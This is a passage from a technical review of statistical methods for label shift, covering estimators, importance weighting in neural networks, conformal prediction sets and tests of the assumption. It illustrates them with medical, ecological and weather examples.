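A doubly robust estimator combines two models and gives the right answer in large samples if at least one is correct. Lee and colleagues' estimator allows both rho and the model for Y given X to be wrong at once, a property they call double flexibility.

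The estimator still requires one set of quantities to be correct, the averages of functions of X among cases with the same outcome. Lee and colleagues estimate these from the source data by averaging over cases with similar outcomes. This smooths only over Y, so it avoids the difficulty of estimating the full distribution of many covariates. If these averages were wrong, b would be wrong too, and the estimator would again depend on the density ratio. A correct rho makes the estimator valid with any b, so it is doubly robust in the usual sense for the pair rho and b.

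Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, study the easier case where researchers have recorded some of the target's outcomes. They prove that even in this case, under common ways of setting up the problem, no estimator for label shift can tolerate errors in all of its auxiliary estimates.

### Coverage in simulations

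Lee and colleagues tested the estimator in the simulation design from an earlier section, with the same wrong guess for rho. The working model for Y given X was also wrong, because it used distorted versions of two of the three covariates. A "singly flexible" version used the same wrong rho but estimated the distribution of Y given X by smoothing the source data.

The table gives results for the target's median from 1,000 simulated datasets. n is the total number of cases from both populations, about half from each. Naive weighting weights each source case by rho*(y) and makes no further correction.

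| Estimator | Bias, n = 500 | Standard error, n = 500 | Coverage, n = 500 | Coverage, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive weighting, wrong rho | 0.20 | 0.17 | 80.2% | 56.0% |
| Doubly flexible, both models wrong | -0.01 | 0.19 | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Singly flexible, wrong rho | 0.00 | 0.15 | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| Naive weighting, true rho | 0.00 | 0.13 | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Median of the hidden target outcomes | 0.00 | 0.08 | 94.6% | 95.9% |

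Confidence intervals from naive weighting with the wrong rho become less likely to contain the true value as the sample grows, because the bias stays at 0.20 while the standard error falls. The doubly flexible estimator has almost no bias, but its standard error is more than twice that of the median computed from the actual target outcomes.

For the mean, the doubly flexible intervals covered the true value 94.3% of the time at n = 500 and 95.5% at n = 1,000. The intervals from naive weighting with the wrong rho almost always covered it, even though the estimates were too high by about 0.19. Their estimated standard errors were nearly 50% larger than the actual ones, which made the intervals wide enough to include the true value despite the bias. The standard errors were probably too large because the formula ignores the rescaling of the weights in each sample. Lee and colleagues attribute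 the excess coverage to the bias, but bias alone would reduce coverage.

The doubly flexible estimator was also much more precise for the mean. At n = 500, its standard error was 0.13 with both models wrong, compared with 0.23 for naive weighting with the true rho. A few source cases with high outcomes get very large weights in the naive estimate, and subtracting b(x) from y reduces their influence.

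The cancellation can't be exact for the median, because it would require a function b(X) that averages 1 among cases just below the median and 0 among cases just above it. These cases have almost the same covariates, so the average of b has to change gradually. The estimator therefore relies on an approximation, which worked well in these simulations.

The proof that the estimates follow a normal distribution in large samples also has a gap when Y is continuous. Lee and colleagues support the proof with a lemma stating that the equation for a has a stable solution, although they also call the equation ill-posed. The lemma can't be true under the smoothness they assume, because adding a fast enough oscillation to a barely changes the other side of the equation. This problem doesn't arise with a finite list of outcomes, because the equation then involves only an invertible matrix. For continuous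 outcomes, the simulations are therefore the main evidence that the intervals have the right coverage.

### Organ failure scores in intensive care

Lee and colleagues also applied the method to SOFA scores from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one American hospital. The score runs from 0 to 24, and the 16 covariates include blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results. The source was 11,695 patients with private, government or self-pay insurance, and the target was 4,996 patients with Medicaid or Medicare. All were under 65.

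For the working density ratio, they fitted a gamma distribution to the source's scores and increased its shape parameter by one. This ratio is almost exactly proportional to the score, so a patient with a score of 8 counts twice as much as one with a score of 4, and a patient with a score of 0 counts for almost nothing. As in the liver study, they hid the target's outcomes and used them only for an oracle estimate.

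| Estimator | Mean score, with 95% interval | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive weighting | 4.05 [3.94, 4.17] | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Doubly flexible | 3.76 [3.60, 3.92] | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Singly flexible | 3.75 [3.66, 3.85] | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Oracle | 3.74 [3.66, 3.82] | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The naive interval for the mean excludes the oracle estimate, while both flexible estimates are within 0.02 of it. This shows that the new estimator can correct the error caused by a bad guess. We can't tell how much the method improves on making no correction, because Lee and colleagues don't report the source's average score.

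The intervals for the percentiles are less credible. The doubly flexible estimate of the median has a standard error of 0.033, compared with 0.055 for the oracle. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the larger source sample, but the minimum derived above applies to percentiles too, and more source data can't lower it. The formula for percentiles also assumes a continuous outcome, but these scores are whole numbers.

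Lee and colleagues checked the label shift assumption by testing, for each covariate separately, whether it differed between the two groups among patients with the same score. The p-values ranged from 0.460 to 0.628, and they concluded that the assumption was sensible. But separate tests can miss a change in how the covariates are related to one another.

There are also reasons to doubt the assumption. The SOFA score is partly calculated from the platelet count, which is one of the covariates, so the causal argument for label shift doesn't apply to that covariate. People under 65 also usually qualify for Medicare through disability or kidney failure, so Medicare patients might have worse kidneys and healthier organs elsewhere than other patients with the same total score. Three of the covariates measure blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail.

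### Estimating the density ratio in stages

A bad guess for rho doesn't bias the doubly flexible estimate, but it makes it less precise. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) replaces the guess with an estimate of rho. The paper later appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2026), but the results below come from the 2025 version.

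They approximate q(y₀), the height of the target's outcome distribution at a point y₀, by averaging a narrow bump-shaped function centred on y₀ over the target's outcomes. The doubly flexible estimator can estimate this average without knowing rho. Dividing the result by an estimate of p(y₀) gives the density ratio at that point.

They repeat this at several points and join the results into a curve. They can then improve the curve by rerunning the procedure with the estimated curve in place of the original guess. Finally, they use the first or the improved curve to estimate θ.

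Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this final estimate has the smallest large-sample variance of any regular estimator. The result requires the estimated curve to approach the true one, at any speed, and the errors of the model for Y given X to shrink faster than n^(-1/4), where n is the number of source cases. If that model is wrong, the first stage can still produce a valid curve, which Lee and colleagues present as an advantage over ReTaSA, but the final estimate is no longer guaranteed to have the smallest variance.

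The weakness in the theory for continuous outcomes matters more here, because this paper has a similar lemma about a stable solution and a narrow bump is harder to reproduce than a mean. In the meter example, no function of the reading has an average that follows a bump much narrower than the meter's error. Lee and colleagues' bumps narrow only with the sixteenth root of the sample size, so halving their width would take 65,536 times as much data. In practice, the estimated curve is therefore heavily smoothed.

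It was still accurate enough to help in simulations with 500 cases in total. The table gives the standard error and the coverage of 95% intervals for the target's mean and variance.

| Estimator | Mean: standard error | Mean: coverage | Variance: standard error | Variance: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive weighting, wrong rho | 0.118 | 22.0% | 0.278 | 81.9% |
| Doubly flexible | 0.135 | 95.1% | 0.312 | 95.9% |
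| Singly flexible | 0.134 | 95.2% | 0.295 | 95.7% |
| Efficient, improved curve | 0.119 | 96.6% | 0.226 | 96.8% |
| Efficient, true rho | 0.115 | 96.1% | 0.218 | 96.1% |

Estimating rho reduced the standard error by about 12% for the mean and 28% for the variance, relative to the doubly flexible estimator. Knowing the true rho would have reduced both standard errors only slightly further. Using the first curve instead of the improved one made little difference.

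### Prediction-powered inference

The efficient estimator resembles prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. As in the earlier example with AI judges, the method uses a small sample of n cases with recorded outcomes to correct a model's predictions for a large sample of N other cases. The estimate of a mean is

average of f(X) in the large sample - average of {f(X) - Y} in the small sample.

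Angelopoulos and colleagues call the correction the rectifier. The 95% interval extends

1.96 √(variance of {f(X) - Y}/n + variance of f(X)/N)

to either side of the estimate. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 and are unrelated to its predictions, and the samples contain 400 and 100,000 cases. The recorded outcomes alone give a margin of 0.98, and the combined estimate gives 0.30. A bad model makes the interval wider but not invalid, since the rectifier measures the model's errors.

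The same idea works for medians and regression coefficients, because each is the value at which some average equals zero. For each candidate value, the researcher estimates that average from the predictions and corrects it with the recorded outcomes. The confidence interval contains every candidate value for which the corrected average could plausibly be zero.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, show that the basic method generally reaches the smallest possible variance only if the model's predictions equal the true average of Y given X. They still recommend it for its simplicity. With a suitable weight on the rectifier, its large-sample variance is never higher than that of an estimate from the recorded outcomes alone.

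These guarantees assume that both samples come from the same population. In the meter example, the model 2 + 0.8x has an average error of zero in the source, so the rectifier is zero and the estimate for the target is 14 instead of 15. The efficient estimator of Lee and colleagues has the same two parts, but it replaces the prediction f(X) with b(X) and weights each error in the source by the estimated rho(y).

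Angelopoulos and colleagues also developed a version for label shift. According to Lee and colleagues, it works only for categorical outcomes, much like Lipton and colleagues' method, and wasn't designed to minimise variance.

### Plankton counts and winter temperatures

Both groups used images from an underwater camera at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to count plankton. The source is 421,238 labelled images from 2013, and the target is 329,832 images from 2014, by which time the mix of plankton and other material had changed. A neural network classified the images. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that their label-shift interval contained the true count for 2014, while an interval based on the uncorrected predictions did not.

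Lee and colleagues also estimated the average November and December temperature in Szeged, Hungary, using daily humidity as the only covariate. The source sample covers 3,348 days from January to October, and the target sample covers 671 days from the other two months, all between 2006 and 2016.

| Method | Plankton count | Width of 95% interval | Temperature (°C), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
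| Prediction-powered inference for label shift | 39,176 | 8,466 | |
| Naive weighting | 39,152 | 578 | 5.54 [5.24, 5.84] |
| Doubly flexible | | | 4.27 [3.28, 5.26] |
| Singly flexible | 39,152 | 662 | 4.00 [3.68, 4.31] |
| Efficient, improved curve | 39,152 | 433 | 4.13 [3.88, 4.38] |

The efficient and prediction-powered estimates of the plankton count are almost identical, but the efficient interval is about a twentieth as wide. Naive weighting did well here because Lee and colleagues calculated its density ratio from the network's confusion matrix, but its interval doesn't account for uncertainty in that ratio.

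The efficient interval for plankton is 433 wide, which is narrower than the method's theory allows. About 11.9% of the 2014 images show plankton. If the images are a random sample from a larger population, the count would have a standard deviation of about 186 across samples, even if experts identified every image without error. A 95% interval would then have to be at least 728 wide. A narrower interval could be right for the number of plankton in these images alone, but it would require a different formula. The reported width therefore probably overstates the precision.

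The network's measured error rates may also be too low. Lee and colleagues' description suggests that its training data included images from 2013, the same year they used to measure its errors. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on images it was trained on.

The Szeged interval looks too narrow as well. Even if all 671 daily temperatures were known, a standard error of 0.126 would require them to have a standard deviation of at most 3.3 degrees. That seems low for a period that runs from mild autumn to midwinter frost. The formula also treats the days as independent, but a cold day usually follows another cold day, so 671 days contain less information than 671 independent observations.

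Lee and colleagues report neither the actual average temperature nor a test of label shift for these data. The label shift assumption requires days with the same temperature to be equally humid on average throughout the year. If a day at 8 °C is more humid in November than in March, and humid days are usually cold, some of the extra humidity will count as evidence of cold, and the estimated temperature will be too low. More data would narrow the confidence interval around that wrong estimate.

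## Correcting a model's predictions for the target

Once a researcher has estimated rho(y), they can correct the source model's predictions in two ways. They can keep the model and apply the updating formula to its probabilities, or they can refit the model, weighting each source case by rho(y), which is called importance weighting.

### When adjusting and refitting agree

Researchers usually fit a model by minimising its average loss, which measures how badly the predictions match the outcomes. Under label shift, weighting turns the source's average loss into the target's:

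E_P[rho(Y) × loss] = E_Q[loss].

With enough data, a weighted fit finds the model that performs best in the target. If the model is flexible enough, its probabilities will equal q(y | x), which is also what the updating formula gives.

Label shift changes only the intercept of a correctly specified logistic regression. In *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) fitted a logistic model to simulated data with and without weights that balanced the two classes. The weighted model gave almost the same probabilities as the unweighted model with only its intercept changed.

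The two methods give different results when the model is wrong. In Scott's meningitis example, where the study has equal numbers of cases and controls, adjusting the probabilities would leave the straight-line slope at 2.61, while weighting would change it to 1.89, the slope in the population.

Adjusting also requires a probability for every possible outcome. The blood sugar prediction 2 + 0.8x is a single number, so there are no probabilities to multiply by rho(y). Refitting with weights would give the target's slope directly, which is 0.5 if the variance of blood sugar in the target is 1.

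### What large weights cost

Weighting usually makes estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate them. The effective sample size measures this loss:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of case i. It is the number of equally weighted observations that would give an equally precise average, if every observation has the same variance.

Suppose half of the 1,000 people in the source sample have a disease that affects 5% of the target population. The weights are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for people with the disease and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for people without it. Over all 1,000 people, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 1,810, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,810, or about 552. Standard errors are about 35% larger than they would be with 1,000 equally weighted people.

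The table applies the formula to this example, its reverse, and two earlier ones.

| Source and target | Share with the outcome, source to target | Weights with and without the outcome | Effective size, share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced study, rare disease | 50% to 5% | 0.1 and 1.9 | 55% |
| The reverse | 5% to 50% | 10 and 0.53 | 19% |
| Pneumonia, August to January | 0.1% to 5% | 50 and 0.95 | 29% |
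| Malignant breast masses, iCAD to Duke | 99.6% to 46% | 0.46 and 121 | 1.5% |

The 449 masses in the iCAD data would provide only about as much information as seven equally weighted ones. The loss can be even worse with continuous outcomes. If blood sugar has a variance of 4 in the source and 1 in the target, the effective size is about 66% of n. If the variances are swapped, the average squared weight is infinite, because very high and very low levels are much more common in the target.

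The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb. In the earlier study of 500 cases and 500 controls with one yes-or-no exposure, weighting does not reduce precision, because it multiplies both counts of cases by 0.1 and both counts of controls by 1.9, and these factors cancel in the odds ratio. But a program that treats the weights as numbers of people will report a standard error of 0.296 for the log odds ratio instead of the correct 0.128, as if the study had only 50 cases. A "robust" standard error, which treats each weighted person as one observation, avoids this mistake.

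### Weights in large neural networks

In a large neural network, importance weights may have no lasting effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks assigned more images to the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had almost disappeared.

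A large network can classify every training case correctly, so it doesn't have to get some wrong to get others right. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why weighting the cases then doesn't change the boundary a linear classifier eventually learns. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, training with the standard loss, cross-entropy, gradually moves the boundary to the middle of the widest gap between the classes. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including three copies of a case, and copies don't change the gap. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended the theory to deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

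The weights should have no effect when the correct label is certain. If a photograph clearly shows a cat, the correct probability of "cat" is 1 in both populations, and the updating formula leaves it unchanged. Byrd and Lipton therefore, in another experiment, deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images in each class so that the correct probabilities were no longer 0 or 1. The weights still had surprisingly little effect.

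Stopping training early preserves some of the effect of weighting. Lipton and colleagues had trained their weighted networks on CIFAR-10 for only 10 passes, while Byrd and Lipton found that accuracy could take up to 200 passes to settle. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also restored part of the effect, but the strength of the penalty determined how much the weights mattered. Removing images from one class changed the predictions more reliably than weighting did.

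Vo (2025) repeated some of these experiments in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. Networks trained with different importance weights gave similar results after about 230 passes through the training data when it contained equal numbers of cats and dogs. When the numbers were unequal, weighting did not correct the imbalance, even with L2 regularisation. The study used only three runs per setting.

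In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examined why weights help early in training. They trained a network on two common digits, with 100 images each, and two rare ones, with 10 each. Without weights, it learned to distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned both by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting changes the order of learning but not the final result.

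Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' fading effect during training to the loss function rather than the size of the network. For a correctly classified case at distance z from the boundary, the cross-entropy loss shrinks roughly like e^(-z). Multiplying it by a weight of 100 gives e^(-(z - 4.6)), which is equivalent to moving the case 4.6 units closer to the boundary. This shift becomes negligible as training continues and z grows. With a loss that shrinks like 1/z, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the distance by 100, which matters however large z becomes.

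Wang and colleagues found that the new loss improved accuracy by as much as 9 percentage points over weighted cross-entropy in experiments on photographs of cats and dogs and of faces. However, rho(y) is no longer the best weight with this loss. In a simulation where one class was about ten times as common as the other, a weight of about 1,000 for the rare class worked better than 10.

Adjusting the probabilities after training avoids these difficulties, as long as the probabilities are well calibrated. Another option is to weight the training examples only when fitting a small part of the network. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this approach for the last layer.

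### Moving the threshold

Predictions often lead to decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Suppose that failing to treat a sick patient does four times as much harm as treating a healthy one. Treatment is then worthwhile if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The same threshold applies in any population, as long as the probabilities have been corrected for that population.

A doctor who has only the uncorrected probabilities can find the matching threshold from the odds formula. If t is the threshold on the corrected probability, the source model's odds must be at least

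[t / (1 - t)] × [rho(0) / rho(1)].

If half of the source and 5% of the target have the disease, the second factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19. A 20% risk in the target, or odds of 0.25, then matches uncorrected odds of 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, a probability of about 83%. Treating everyone whose uncorrected prediction is above 20% would therefore include many patients whose actual risk is below 20%.

With two outcomes, moving the threshold and correcting the probabilities lead to the same decisions, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out.

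Some users choose a threshold to limit the share of false alarms among flagged cases. This share is one minus the positive predictive value, so for a given threshold it rises as the disease becomes rarer. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more sick people. Guéneau and colleagues prove that, for any limit on false alarms, a model's highest achievable sensitivity never rises when the disease becomes rarer. Correcting the probabilities for label shift can't improve this trade-off, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

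### Thirty medical image tasks

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues measured the effects of changing outcome frequencies. They trained networks for 30 medical tasks with two to eight classes, using images such as X-rays, brain scans and colonoscopy pictures. They tuned and tested the networks on separate images, then created label shift by selecting target images so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

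The networks' calibration generally got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling didn't fix this, because a single number can't correct for changes in several class frequencies. Godau and colleagues instead fitted a temperature and a constant for each class, as in BCTS, and weighted the calibration cases by rho(y). This kept the calibration error close to zero even at a ratio of ten to one. The weights worked here because they affected only a few numbers, while the network stayed fixed.

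Choosing the most probable class after this correction reduced the error rate by 25% on average, compared with using the uncorrected probabilities. A reduction of that size would lower an error rate of 12%, for example, to 9%. The gain persisted when the researchers deliberately entered slightly wrong class frequencies. However, they did not estimate those frequencies from unlabelled images, so the experiments don't include all the errors that would arise in practice.

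Thresholds tuned on the original test images did not work well in the target. The reported accuracy could also be very misleading, differing from accuracy in the target by up to 18 percentage points for uncorrected models and 41 points for corrected ones. The larger figure doesn't mean that correction made the models worse, because a classifier that always chooses the more common of two classes is right for 50% of a balanced test set and 91% of a target where that class outnumbers the other ten to one, a difference of 41 points.

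To estimate accuracy in the target, a researcher can weight the accuracy for each outcome by q(y). Godau and colleagues recommend this calculation with a penalty for each kind of error. Such precautions seem rare. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 research works that used the same image collections explicitly mentioned recalibration.

### Prediction sets

Instead of a single diagnosis, a doctor may want a list that contains the correct one with a known probability. Conformal prediction produces such a list, called a prediction set. Leaving out a small random adjustment, one version with 90% coverage works as follows:

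1. Set aside some source cases that played no part in training the model.
2. For each of these cases, add up the predicted probabilities from the most probable outcome down to the true one. The total is the case's score.
3. Find the threshold that 90% of the scores do not exceed, with a small allowance for the finite sample.
4. For a new patient, calculate a score for each possible outcome in the same way, and include every outcome whose score does not exceed the threshold.

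If the new patients come from the source population, the sets contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average. This is true even if the model is badly calibrated, although a bad model usually produces larger sets.

Label shift can break the coverage guarantee of prediction sets. Suppose the sets contain the true outcome for 98% of healthy people and 58% of sick people. If 20% of the source population is sick, overall coverage is 90%. In a target population where 80% are sick, coverage falls to 66%.

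Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct this by weighting the scores in step 3. To decide whether outcome y belongs in a patient's set, they give source case i the weight

rho(yᵢ) / [Σ rho(yⱼ) + rho(y)],

where the sum runs over all the cases from step 1. The remaining weight goes to the new patient, who provisionally receives the highest possible score, 1. If rho is correct, the sets have at least the intended coverage in the target. If rho is an estimate, the proof guarantees this only in the limit, as the estimate approaches the true value.

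A simulation repeated 1,000 times used three classes that made up 10%, 60% and 30% of the source and 30%, 20% and 50% of the target. Uncorrected prediction sets fell short of the intended coverage, while sets corrected with the true rho or an estimate from black box shift estimation (BBSE) reached it. On real wine quality data, the true rho gave coverage close to the intended level, and the estimated rho gave slightly lower coverage.

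Prediction sets can have correct overall coverage but poor coverage of a rare outcome. If 5% of the target is sick, the sets could be wrong for every sick person and still cover 95% of the population. Podkopaev and Ramdas also consider using a separate threshold for each outcome. Coverage is then at least 90% among people with each outcome, and label shift does not change it, so there is no need to estimate rho. But this method needs enough source cases of every outcome. If an outcome has fewer than nine, every set must include it to guarantee 90% coverage.

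*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) accounts for errors in the estimated rho by calculating a confidence interval for each density ratio and allowing for these intervals when building the prediction sets. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee might be that, with 95% confidence, the sets from this particular sample miss the true outcome at most 10% of the time.

The intervals matter because a small error in rho can reduce coverage below the intended level. In the example above, the sets have 90% coverage if 20% of the target is sick. If the plausible range is 15% to 25%, coverage could be from 92% to 88%, so a cautious researcher would need larger sets. In experiments on five datasets, the PAC method produced smaller sets than several other methods that provide the same guarantee. According to the paper, the method has room for improvement when the calibration sample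 or the shift is small.

### Corrected predictions in a scientific comparison

Scientists also use classifiers to label data that they then analyse. In *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions*, Evans, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) studied how cells deliver receptors to their surface. Under a microscope, each delivery appears as a puff of light, but most bright spots are something else. Biologists want to know how common the puffs are under different experimental conditions and what they look like.

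The researchers had hand labels for 134,127 spots in 18 cells. They trained a classifier on cells from two conditions, in which about 1% of spots were puffs, and applied it to a third condition as if its labels were unknown. They then estimated the share of puffs with and without a correction for label shift. To measure coverage, they repeated the analysis on new datasets drawn from the real data.

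| Method | Share of puffs | 95% interval | Coverage in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected probabilities | 2.9% | | |
| BBSE | 4.3% | 3.9% to 4.9% | 19% |
| EM | 5.0% | 4.7% to 5.5% | 95% |
| Hand labels | 5.1% | | |

Without a correction, the difference between the conditions would have looked much too small. BBSE removed most of the error, but its remaining bias was large compared with the width of its intervals.

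Evans and colleagues computed the intervals with a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew new samples, with replacement, from both the training data and the target data, and each time trained a new classifier and re-estimated the share of puffs. The intervals therefore account for uncertainty in the classifier, which an ordinary interval for a proportion would ignore. The 95% coverage applies to repeated pairs of training and target samples. If a laboratory uses one classifier for many experiments, an error in that classifier will affect all of them.

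They also estimated how smoothly light spreads in a puff, on average. The average from hand labels was -2.87 on their smoothness scale. Weighting each spot by its corrected probability of being a puff gave -2.85, while the uncorrected probabilities gave -2.95. Using only the spots that the corrected classifier labelled as puffs also gave -2.95, because spots with high predicted probabilities tended to have low smoothness values. The 95% interval from the corrected weights was -3.00 to -2.73. In simulations, such intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

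Smoothness did not satisfy the label shift assumption, so Evans and colleagues left it out of the classifier. They chose features whose distributions looked similar across conditions, both among puffs and among other spots. They appear to have used the third condition's hand labels for this comparison, which a laboratory with only unlabelled data could not do. Features that violate the assumption can make interval estimates unreliable. In two simulations where the covariates of one class were distributed differently in the training and target data, 95% intervals for the share of cases contained the true value only 7% and 71% of the time.

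## Checking the assumption, and what happens when it fails

The same data can give very different answers under label shift and covariate shift. The earlier test, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, was positive for 24% of the target population. Rogan and Gladen's formula, which assumes label shift, put the prevalence at 20%. Now suppose half the people in the source population have the disease.

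Under covariate shift, people with the same test result have the same chance of disease in both populations. In the source, that chance is 0.4/0.45 = 89% after a positive result and 0.1/0.55 = 18% after a negative one. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* describes a standard estimate that averages these source predictions over the target's covariates. The result is 0.24 × 0.889 + 0.76 × 0.182, or about 35%.

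The table shows what each assumption implies for 1,000 people in the target.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive test | 160 | 213 |
| Sick, negative test | 40 | 138 |
| Healthy, positive test | 80 | 27 |
| Healthy, negative test | 720 | 622 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 61% |
| Specificity | 90% | 96% |

Both columns contain 240 positive tests, so both fit the data exactly, and testing more people in the target population would not show which column is right. Without an assumption that connects the two populations, any prevalence from 0 to 100% is consistent with 24% of tests being positive.

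Diagnosing a few people in the target population would help much more. Of 50 people with positive tests, about 33 would be sick under label shift and 44 under covariate shift.

The two assumptions can also both hold. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of covariates that fully determine the outcome. If the test were perfect, both calculations would give a prevalence of 24%. According to the textbook, label shift methods are often preferable in such cases because an outcome with a few categories is easier to work with than an image.

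### What the covariates alone can reveal

Without outcome data from the target population, a researcher can only check whether the distribution of covariates there could be a mixture of the distributions in the source's outcome groups. In the example, any share of positive tests between 10% and 80% could come from such a mixture. A share of 5% would rule out label shift, but a share of 24% would not be evidence for or against it.

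More detailed covariates allow a stricter check. Suppose the test can also come back "unclear", and does so for 20% of sick people and 20% of healthy people. Under label shift, 20% of the target population must get an unclear result at any prevalence, so if 35% do, the assumption is false.

Passing the check doesn't prove label shift, because other changes can look like a change in prevalence. In the invented pneumonia clinic, suppose that flu raises the share of patients without pneumonia who cough from 20% to 25%. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, 28.25% of all patients cough. The formula then gives a prevalence of 11.8%, and the clinic can't detect the error from the number of coughs.

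Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source cases by the estimated rho(y) and comparing their covariates with the target's. They use a kernel two-sample test, which compares the averages of a large family of functions of the covariates. This can reveal differences in the covariates' averages, their spread and the relations between them. The test has to use features other than the classifier's predictions, because black box shift estimation chooses density ratios that make those predictions match.

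Lipton and colleagues also warn that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds if an unobserved variable affects both the covariates and the outcome. Label shift may still be a good approximation in samples of ordinary size.

### Testing with some target outcomes

If researchers have recorded some target outcomes, they can test the label shift assumption directly. For example, they can train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases with the same outcome. Under label shift, no classifier can do this better than chance. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides formal tests for several kinds of shift.

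Qiu and colleagues instead test whether a violation affects the estimate of interest. Their method combines source and target data under an assumption such as label shift, and their test checks whether the result approaches the correct value for the target. If covariate shift were true in the opening example, 100 randomly chosen target patients with known diagnoses would give a prevalence of about 35%, with a standard error of 4.8 points. A precise label shift estimate of 20% would clearly conflict with that. Qiu and colleagues also show that if the assumption is false and the populations overlap only partly, the combined estimate can move arbitrarily far from the truth as the samples grow.

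Testing each covariate separately, as in the intensive-care study, is much weaker. Suppose that in both populations, half of sick people have a fever and half have a rash. Among sick people, the symptoms are independent in the source, so 25% have both, but always occur together in the target, so 50% have both. Separate tests would find no difference. But if healthy people never have both symptoms, a researcher who estimates the target's prevalence from the share of people with both would get twice the true figure.

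Tests on small samples can also miss serious violations. Suppose the test from the opening example has a specificity of 90% in the source but only 80% in the target, where 20% of people are sick. Then 32% of the target tests positive, and the formula gives a prevalence of 31%. With 50 healthy people from each population, a test at the 5% level would detect the drop in specificity only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 from each. This is why the non-significant tests on the liver and intensive-care data were weak support for label shift. A confidence interval for the difference in specificity would be more useful than a p-value, because it shows how large the violation could plausibly be.

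### A diagnostic for medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to find out which kind of shift has occurred without any target diagnoses. They compare new images with a reference set from the population in which researchers validated the model. Besides the model's predicted probabilities, they use a second network that has learned to summarise images without seeing any diagnoses. The procedure has four steps:

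1. Compare the predicted probabilities and the image summaries between the two sets. If neither differs significantly, report no shift.
2. Estimate how common each diagnosis is in the new images, and resample the reference set to match.
3. Compare the image summaries again. If the difference is no longer significant, report a prevalence shift.
4. If it is still significant, the appearance of the images has changed. If the predicted probabilities differed before the resampling but not after it, report both kinds of shift. Otherwise, report only a change in appearance.

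Roschewitz and colleagues call a change in appearance "covariate shift", but the procedure can't check whether the chance of disease given the image has stayed the same.

They tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created shifts by changing the share of images that had each diagnosis, came from each scanner or data source, or came from women. The procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. When prevalence and appearance changed together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images, ranging from 75% to 100% across the data sets and kinds of shift.

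The experiments also show that a test can easily miss a real change. A test that compared only the predicted probabilities, as Lipton and colleagues' test does, detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of chest X-rays that came from women. A test at the 5% level would report a change about 5% of the time even if nothing had changed. The image summaries had the opposite weakness and detected, on average, fewer than half of the prevalence shifts, even with 1,000 images.

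A diagnosis of "prevalence shift" is therefore less certain than a diagnosis of changed appearance. The procedure reports a prevalence shift when a test detects no remaining difference, but the test can miss a real difference if the sample is small or the summaries omit the relevant detail. The estimation method in step 2 also assumes label shift, so if a change in appearance looks just like a change in prevalence, step 2 will adjust for the wrong thing and step 3 will not detect the error.

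### When cases with the same outcome look different

*RLSbench* points out that the label shift assumption can fail even for disease prevalence, the standard example. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive tests changed at the same time as the treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus itself.

It is still unclear how often differences between real populations come close to label shift. *RLSbench*, Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments and the studies from 2025 and 2026 described below all use shifts that researchers created by selecting or combining images or other records. They measure how well methods perform under particular shifts, but not how common those shifts are.

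*RLSbench* replaces label shift with a weaker assumption, "relaxed label shift". The outcome frequencies may change by any amount, but the covariates of cases with the same outcome may change only a little. For some measure of distance D and a small number ε,

D(p(x | y), q(x | y)) ≤ ε for every outcome y.

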